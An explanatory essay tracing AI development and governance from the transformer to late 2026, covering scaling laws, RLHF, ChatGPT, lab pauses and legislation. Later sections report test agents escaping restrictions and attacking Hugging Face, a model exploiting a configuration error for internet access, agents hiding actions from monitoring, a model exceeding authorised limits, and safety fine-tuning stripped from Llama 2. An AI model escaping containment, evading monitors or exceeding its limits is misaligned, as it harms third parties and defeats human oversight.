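Google could have kept the transformer secret, but its researchers presented it as a better way to translate text, and it would be unfair to expect them to have foreseen that it might lead to an AI catastrophe. Other researchers had been using a simpler form of the same idea since 2014, so secrecy might have delayed progress by a year or two.

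OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, from January 2020, is a better candidate because its authors understood what they had found. They trained many models of different sizes and showed that performance improves predictably with size, data and computing power. For size, the relationship is roughly

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, and neither data nor computing power is in short supply. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the formula implies a fall of about 30%. A company could now estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying for it, although the formula did not tell it what the model would be able to do.

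OpenAI partly answered that question with GPT-3 in May 2020. The model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, often after seeing only a few examples, though nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. OpenAI protected the model by keeping its parameters private, and let customers use it over the internet. But it also published a detailed paper, which showed competitors that building such a model was worthwhile.

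### How long others took to match GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier studied how much this helped competitors. He compiled case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large models. For each model he estimated the date, the cost and the size of the team, and tried to establish whether its developers had copied an existing model, improved on published research, downloaded somebody else's work or made the same discovery independently.

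DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers could download it with Meta's approval. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, while Meta spent about $6 million on its replication. Better chips explain part of the difference, and published methods and software explain another part.

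For smaller groups, the main obstacles were computing power and then expertise. Google and DeepMind had both, and Cottier concluded that they had lacked only the insight that such models were useful and would predictably improve with size. If OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, he estimated that someone else would have discovered the laws or built an equally capable model in about six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

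OpenAI could therefore have delayed its competitors by publishing later or attracting less attention. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free software. OpenAI did hold the paper back, for about four months by Cottier's estimate, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. But each month of waiting carried some risk that another laboratory would publish first and get the credit.

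Cottier warned that many of his conclusions rested on intuition rather than hard evidence. His estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived shows how much such judgements matter. He combined three answers. The average trend in computing power pointed to a model of that size 25 months later than GPT-3 actually appeared. An adjustment for the fact that leading models run ahead of the average reduced this to two months, and one researcher's offhand remark suggested twelve. Cottier gave them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

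0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Excluding the first answer reduces the result to about five months. That answer is also the least relevant, because nobody expected the world's most expensive language model to be average.

A discovery made six months early would not necessarily bring AGI forward by six months. Chip factories are built on a separate schedule, and a company that learns about scaling late can start with a larger model. AGI would therefore arrive less than six months earlier, though nobody knows how much less.

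### Why a short lag is hard to interpret

Followers have since caught up faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

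The 2026 lag grows to six months if catching up requires the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

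A lag of a few months suggests that no laboratory can delay AI for long by stopping on its own, because others will soon reach the point where it stopped. But the leader may still have a substantial effect on the pace, since the followers may be fast only because they have someone to follow.

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, which fits either interpretation. GPT-3 made no difference to DeepMind if it would have finished Gopher then anyway, but saved it six months if it would otherwise have finished in June 2021. DeepMind had begun enlarging its language models before GPT-3, and the paper sped that work up, so GPT-3 probably saved DeepMind some time, but less than six months.

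The same uncertainty affects the figures for 2026. Developers of open models can learn from a closed model which methods are worth trying and train on its answers. If the leading laboratories had all paused, the open models might have caught up within months and then slowed down. Estimating a laboratory's effect requires knowing when its competitors would have made the same advances without it, which release dates don't show.

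### Training on people's ratings

A model like GPT-3 continues text plausibly, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such a model more likely to answer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published this method, which trains a model on human comparisons, in 2017.

Christiano worked on this at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judged good. He knew this could fail, since people cannot always tell whether an action is good and a system might behave well until it could do harm. He argues that researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study its failures or test improvements, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems.

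RLHF also made models more useful and therefore easier to sell. Christiano guesses that his work on it and on early language models made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not one of the top ten. He "wildly" guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

One LessWrong commenter thought this missed the main commercial effect. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years without causing nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT did, and the commenter saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between the two. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF.

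This estimate covers everyone who worked on RLHF, while Christiano's covers only him, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The main disagreement is over whether another method would have worked nearly as well. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good the models had become. He also thought there was only a modest difference between two versions of OpenAI's model, one trained with RLHF and one without.

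The critic's side gained some evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that insulted and threatened some users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and the critic concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. A participant replied that the chatbot repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so its behavior is weak evidence either way.

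The critic also doubted that other laboratories would have developed RLHF soon, arguing that the only other company with a similar system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's ratings that DeepMind had announced two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow was not an independent discovery either, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped to build it.

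If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the research did little harm, but it also did less good. A defender of the research conceded that researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, because most of the more ambitious methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well on models as small as GPT-3.

Christiano had another reason not to hold AI back by keeping it less useful. He expects most effective safety work to come from people studying systems that are close to being dangerous. If developers discover late how capable their models are, they will increase spending abruptly, and researchers will have less time to study those systems. On this view, some of the time gained by a delay would be lost later, when it would be worth more.

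### A third leading laboratory

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3 and left OpenAI in late 2020. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) lists seven former OpenAI colleagues who founded Anthropic in 2021, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. They made it a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission.

In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei says he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In Business Today (2026), he asks more bluntly why anyone would argue with people whom they don't trust and whose vision they don't share. In an interview summarised by The Decoder, he said that he ran the GPT-3 project, but OpenAI's top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. To Vima adds that Anthropic's founders and their former colleagues had also fought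 over power and credit. These explanations are compatible, since people who distrust their managers usually want more power for themselves.

Critics say Anthropic intensified the race by giving OpenAI and DeepMind another competitor. By the autumn of 2023, Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from companies including Google and Amazon. Many critics accept that it is more careful than other laboratories but think its existence makes everyone hurry.

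Anthropic's founders were betting that a careful laboratory would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra competition would increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if an ordinary laboratory is first to build superintelligence and 20% if a careful one is. If the careful laboratory has a one-in-three chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk to about 26.7%, before counting the extra competition. The laboratory does harm if that competition adds more than 3.3 percentage points of risk. The founders had to guess both the benefit and the added risk, and they had strong personal reasons to be optimistic about both.

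Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's decision shows that a laboratory could wait, but waiting alone gained only a few months.

Some of the competition would have existed without Anthropic, because its founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI or elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round, has argued that the company would have found other investors if he had refused, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money.

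By leaving, the founders also gave up whatever influence they had over OpenAI, which by Amodei's account was not much. That influence might have become more valuable in November 2023, when pressure from OpenAI's staff helped Altman get his job back, but nobody could have planned for that in 2020.

Anthropic's supporters hope that it leads other companies to adopt better safety practices, a "race to the top". The 2026 essay *Two Anthropics* points out that similar safety frameworks at competing laboratories don't prove Anthropic had this effect, because regulatory pressure could also have produced them. The charge that Anthropic sped up the race is similarly hard to prove, because ChatGPT drew in far more money and attention less than two years after Anthropic was founded.

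### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Developers had been able to use similar models for months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

Google reacted within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google feared for its search business and was greatly expanding its AI work. Business Insider (2024) wrote that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly declared a "code red" and brought the company's founders back to help. Prakash (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had forced Google to rush out a competing chatbot, Bard. The first advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

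In 2025, NDTV reported Pichai as saying that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". It had held back because the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. Pichai has an interest in making Google look nearly ready, but his claim is plausible because Google had demonstrated a conversational model in 2021.

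Google later put competitive pressure on OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman declared his own code red in December 2025 because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, and that he promised a better model within a week.

We cannot infer how much sooner powerful AI will arrive from a few months' difference in a product launch. ChatGPT's more important effect was probably on investment, which Christiano and his critic tried to estimate in the discussion of his essay. The critic guessed that the world would spend $200–500 billion on AI in 2023, that this could vary by about half depending on the year, and that half of the variation depended on how well particular products did. By these guesses, product performance accounted for $50–125 billion of variation in spending. The critic credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of this, or 8–20%.

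Christiano had found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because many other things, such as GPT-3 and decisions at Google, had also affected investment. If each were credited with $10 billion, the total would soon look too large. He later noticed that this argument overlooked how independent causes partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, typically move the total by only √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion.

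Christiano accepted an increase of 2% to 5% once he saw how broadly the critic was defining investment. He estimated that without the release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic kept to 8 to 16 weeks, because they expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and saw some chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race. After the estimate of 100 million users came out, the critic raised the figure for ChatGPT's impact by half.

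### Could OpenAI have waited?

OpenAI's executives decided to release ChatGPT. The board could have stopped them, but Helen Toner, then a director, later said that it learned about the release on Twitter. In 2015 Altman had planned to require the board's consent for releases that might compromise humanity's safety, but the executives evidently did not think a chatbot was that kind of release. The board seat that Open Philanthropy had paid for therefore gave it no influence over what was probably OpenAI's most consequential release.

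The executives could not have known how popular ChatGPT would be, but they knew that releases put pressure on competitors, because a month earlier Altman had told the board he wanted to release an open model before another company did. Some people who worried about AI risk had also been warning for two years that RLHF would make language models much easier to sell.

OpenAI could easily have waited to release ChatGPT. It had already trained a better model, GPT-4, which it tested for months and released on 14 March 2023. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how capable language models were by GPT-4's release at the latest. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the excitement would have begun about 15 weeks later, unless another company had released a good chatbot first. OpenAI could also have offered both models only to paying developers, but Google and Anthropic had their own chatbots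 and would probably not have waited years to release them.

The effect on AI risk depends on how much a few weeks of preparation would reduce it. If an extra year of preparation would reduce AI risk by two percentage points, losing Christiano's one to four weeks would increase risk by about 0.04 to 0.15 points, and losing the critic's 8 to 16 weeks would increase it by about 0.3 to 0.6 points. These effects are large for a single product launch but small compared with the losses that pessimists describe. The estimates also leave out most of what the critic feared, which was that Microsoft and Google would become serious competitors and be less careful than the existing laboratories.

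### The public finds out

One reply is that ChatGPT also alerted people who could do something about the risk. Critch's defence of OpenAI relies on this, and Christiano similarly says that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week might even have been good. He adds that in 2018 people were doing so little to reduce AI risk that losing a week mattered little.

If weeks after the wake-up are worth more than weeks before it, the important quantity is the time between the wake-up and the arrival of dangerous AI. The release shortens this time by bringing dangerous AI forward, and lengthens it by bringing the wake-up forward. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public 15 weeks later, the estimates give these results:

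| Estimate | Dangerous AI arrives earlier by | Change in time between wake-up and dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, low | 1 week | 14 weeks longer |
| Christiano, high | 4 weeks | 11 weeks longer |
| Critic, low | 8 weeks | 7 weeks longer |
| Critic, high | 16 weeks | 1 week shorter |

Even across most of the critic's range, the release gave an alerted public more time. The critic later raised the range by half, to 12 to 24 weeks, which puts the result between a gain of three weeks and a loss of nine. The release could therefore have raised the baseline risk while also giving more influence to governments and anyone who could persuade them.

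But the same event alerted investors, so the extra weeks came with richer companies and a faster race. The critic expected regulation to become much harder once both Microsoft and Google were committed to AI. Another participant thought the two companies might welcome rules that were too expensive for smaller competitors, and that a public alarmed by sudden changes in art and writing would also support regulation. Nobody could tell in early 2023 which of them was right, because governments had only just begun to respond.

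## 2023 to 2026: attempts to slow or govern AI development

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. From about this point, ignorance is not much of an excuse, because the people who made the important decisions of the next three years had heard the warnings, and some had issued warnings themselves. Each decision was made by a company, a board or an elected official who could have chosen otherwise.

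### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories included Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They thought the laboratories were in an out-of-control race. They wanted all the main developers to pause in a way outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not agree to one quickly.

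No laboratory agreed. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he made no promise, and the company carried on with other work. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared.

The companies could have arranged a pause more easily in March 2023 than at any time since. No other company had released a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, and only Google and Anthropic seemed close, so an agreement between three American companies would have covered nearly everything the signatories worried about. Governments had the authority to intervene, but they had hardly any staff who could test a large model and no way to find out who was training one.

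The value of a six-month pause is less clear. Chips and training methods would have kept improving, so a laboratory that waited could have resumed with a larger model and made up some of the lost time. If it made up half, dangerous AI would arrive three months later. If a year of preparation cuts AI risk by two percentage points, as in the earlier example about ChatGPT, three months cuts it by half a point. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere and indefinitely.

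In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments also began to act that year. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times the estimated total for GPT-4. In November Britain hosted an international summit and set up an institute to test models. The letter may have helped prompt these actions, though ChatGPT had already got the attention of most politicians. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

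Nobody can recover the six months, but the companies kept their power to pause. They now need more competitors to agree.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They were entitled to do so because OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. People worried about AI risk had valued this arrangement highly.

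The directors had not planned for what would follow the vote, and they gave the staff almost no explanation for it. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision minutes before the public did, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

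The board had lost much of its formal power before that week, once the staff owned valuable shares and Microsoft owned the right to use the technology. The crisis showed how little was left. The directors might have kept some power if they had explained their reasons, chosen a successor the staff respected and waited until after the share sale. It is fair to criticize them for not doing so, because they knew about the sale and Microsoft's rights.

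But a successful dismissal might not have reduced AI risk. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research in a company with ordinary shareholders. The directors were also not trying to stop a particular dangerous system. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The new board stood to benefit from that conclusion, though the previous directors' own statement is consistent with it.

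OpenAI has formally restored part of the arrangement. When it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the non-profit keep the power to appoint the company's directors, and that its safety committee be able to stop a release. The attorneys general can go to court over these conditions, which no one could do in 2023. A director who wanted to overrule a popular chief executive would still face opposition from staff and investors.

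### California's veto

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Probably no existing model had crossed that threshold. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said, after the legislature had softened the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

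Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a reason to cover more models, and an odd reason to leave the largest ones without rules. He also worried that California might drive away an industry its budget depends on, which was probably harder for him to dismiss.

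A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the bill's requirements for disclosure and dropped most of those that could have stopped a company from doing something:

| Duty on large developers | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | yes | yes |
| Report serious incidents | within 72 hours | usually within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | yes | yes |
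| Pay for an independent audit | every year | no |
| Be able to shut the model down | yes | no |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | yes | no |

California has therefore reversed about half of the loss, and the legislature can reverse the rest whenever it has the votes and a willing governor. The veto caused a delay and may have deprived other states of an example. It is hard to argue that it did more harm than that, since under the vetoed bill developers would have written their own safety plans and a court would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care.

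### Publishing the weights

Nobody can recall open weights, whereas a legislature can pass a bill again and a board can dismiss someone a second time. Once a developer uploads a model's weights, it can no longer limit who uses the model, watch for misuse or withdraw it. No government can do so either, because nobody has a list of the computers that hold copies.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta released Llama 2 openly that July, and a year later published a model with 405 billion parameters that it compared with the best closed ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

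Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a model's weights can train it further. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Anyone running an open model can therefore remove the safeguards built into it.

The American government had a chance to restrict open models, but in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised it to only monitor them, because the agency found too little evidence that they added much danger. This was reasonable for the models of the time, since people could find most of the information those models could provide elsewhere, and safety researchers outside the large companies depend on open weights for much of their work.

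Releasing weights is irreversible in the strict sense, but its direct effect on AI risk has probably been small so far, since none of the models published in those years could have taken control from anybody. The more important effect is that it makes a pause less valuable. If the leading companies all stopped tomorrow, everyone else could continue from the best open model, which Epoch AI found to be about four months behind on average. Each new release means they would start from a more capable model.

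Future releases are still a matter of choice, but the United States can't make the choice alone. Xi Jinping has urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

### Anthropic takes back a promise

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards in its policy. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one without that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

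The condition follows the reasoning of the two laboratories in the earlier example, neither of which would wait if it had a close rival. But a promise to pause would matter most in a close race, and one that lapses then does little to reassure a competitor deciding whether to slow down.

Outsiders lost less influence than the headlines suggested when Anthropic rewrote its policy, because the company had always judged its own safeguards and could change the policy at any time. Under the old policy, outsiders could only embarrass the company by quoting it if the company went ahead regardless. Employees probably lost more, because they had been able to cite the policy in arguments with their managers.

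Nine months later Anthropic postponed its next large training run anyway. It has not restored the promise, so the postponement was its managers' choice, and they can reverse it.

### What it costs to stop

OpenAI's original non-profit raised about $135 million in total. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised about 600 times as much, $81.3 billion, in a single share sale. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls it the largest stock market launch in history. The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to a Chinese version of the article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. If a pause lowered that value by one per cent, shareholders would lose about $15 billion.

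Revenue has grown too. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion a year by late September. Customers can switch to a competitor with better models, so a company that pauses alone risks losing existing revenue as well as future revenue.

Investment in data centers and chips also makes it expensive to pause training. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned in the spring to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. A company that buys $100 billion worth and expects them to last five years loses about $1.7 billion each month they sit idle. A pause in training would cost less than this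 because the company would still use many of the chips to serve existing customers, but it has usually borrowed or raised the money on the expectation of better models.

The effect on politics may matter more than the effect on any one decision. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in November 2026 after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a security scandal. Altman had needed his staff and Microsoft to get his job back, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, which they did after 11 days.

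All this makes it expensive for a laboratory to stop alone. Stopping together might even be profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has argued that a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors could see more easily how the companies would make money. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring everyone to slow down would remove both the cost of stopping alone and this legal risk.

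Investors have also been calmer than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. But the delay was short, and the company had other good news that day, including a favourable broker rating, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

### The companies slow down, briefly

Most of the 2026 pauses followed a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

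In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

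Reuters, citing the WSJ, reported that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Dropping a flagship release costs a company money, so this is better evidence of restraint than a public statement.

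But OpenAI alone decided when to begin the September pause and what it had to fix before ending it. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

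Some of the pressure came from staff. Employees had published a letter in July, and in September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed almost at once, but Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips if there were fewer new models, did not agree.

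Many people doubted the motives for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether it was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that businesses lose power over an issue as voters start to care about it. A slowdown could reduce AI risk whether or not Anthropic profits from it, but the motive is a good reason to read the details of any law that Anthropic helps to write.

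On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January, and that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would delay further if it was not satisfied by January. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and related work, joining dozens who already have. Smaller experiments are continuing during the delay.

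Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If a laboratory trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and by less if researchers could do useful work with the old model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, a serious limit that would lengthen the same cycle by up to 50% to 75%.

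Altman and Brockman proposed something different the same day, a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Like the scaling laws, perplexity does not show what a model can do. OpenAI did not say what should happen to a company that exceeds the ceiling.

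The 2023 signatories wanted a six-month pause. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, both well short of that. But no laboratory was willing to pause at all in 2023, and two leading ones have now accepted what Lotz describes as a competitive cost.

### Laws and an accord

Outside China, the European Union now has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $2.1 billion for a company with revenue of $70 billion. The Commission cannot stop a training run in the United States, and a withdrawal order would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.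 But a company that wants European customers must consider the rules before it starts training.

Most efforts to govern AI in the United States have come from the states. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which California included in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

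Trump prefers voluntary commitments from technology companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Under it, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's withdrawn promise shows that a voluntary commitment gives little protection once keeping it is against the company's interests.

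Trump has also refused to slow development. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI needed careful watching, but that the United States opposed global regulation or "anything to control or stifle" it. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said in an interview that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may not have decided, and his inconsistency leaves more room for persuasion than a consistent position would.

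### Congress after the midterms

By the start of December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing the suspension. Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, Everett and Gold thought there was essentially no chance of a law before the midterm elections (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

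The elections changed the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won both chambers, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Much of that was anger about electricity and water. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. Voters who want a data centre moved do not necessarily want to slow the race to superintelligence, but blocking its construction also prevents it from being used to train models.

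Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her and Obernolte's later bill. The new version would make federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws, and would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Amodei has asked for a federal minimum too. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 and 56, so even if they all voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is a lot, but some Republicans already support safety rules, and House members from both parties have started an AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

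### Washington and Beijing

China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks. Later that month, while Xi was visiting Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

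When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Bessent presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they have not settled which operations count as major. The incident channel has advanced less than the September announcement implied. The two sides have agreed in principle to explore it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

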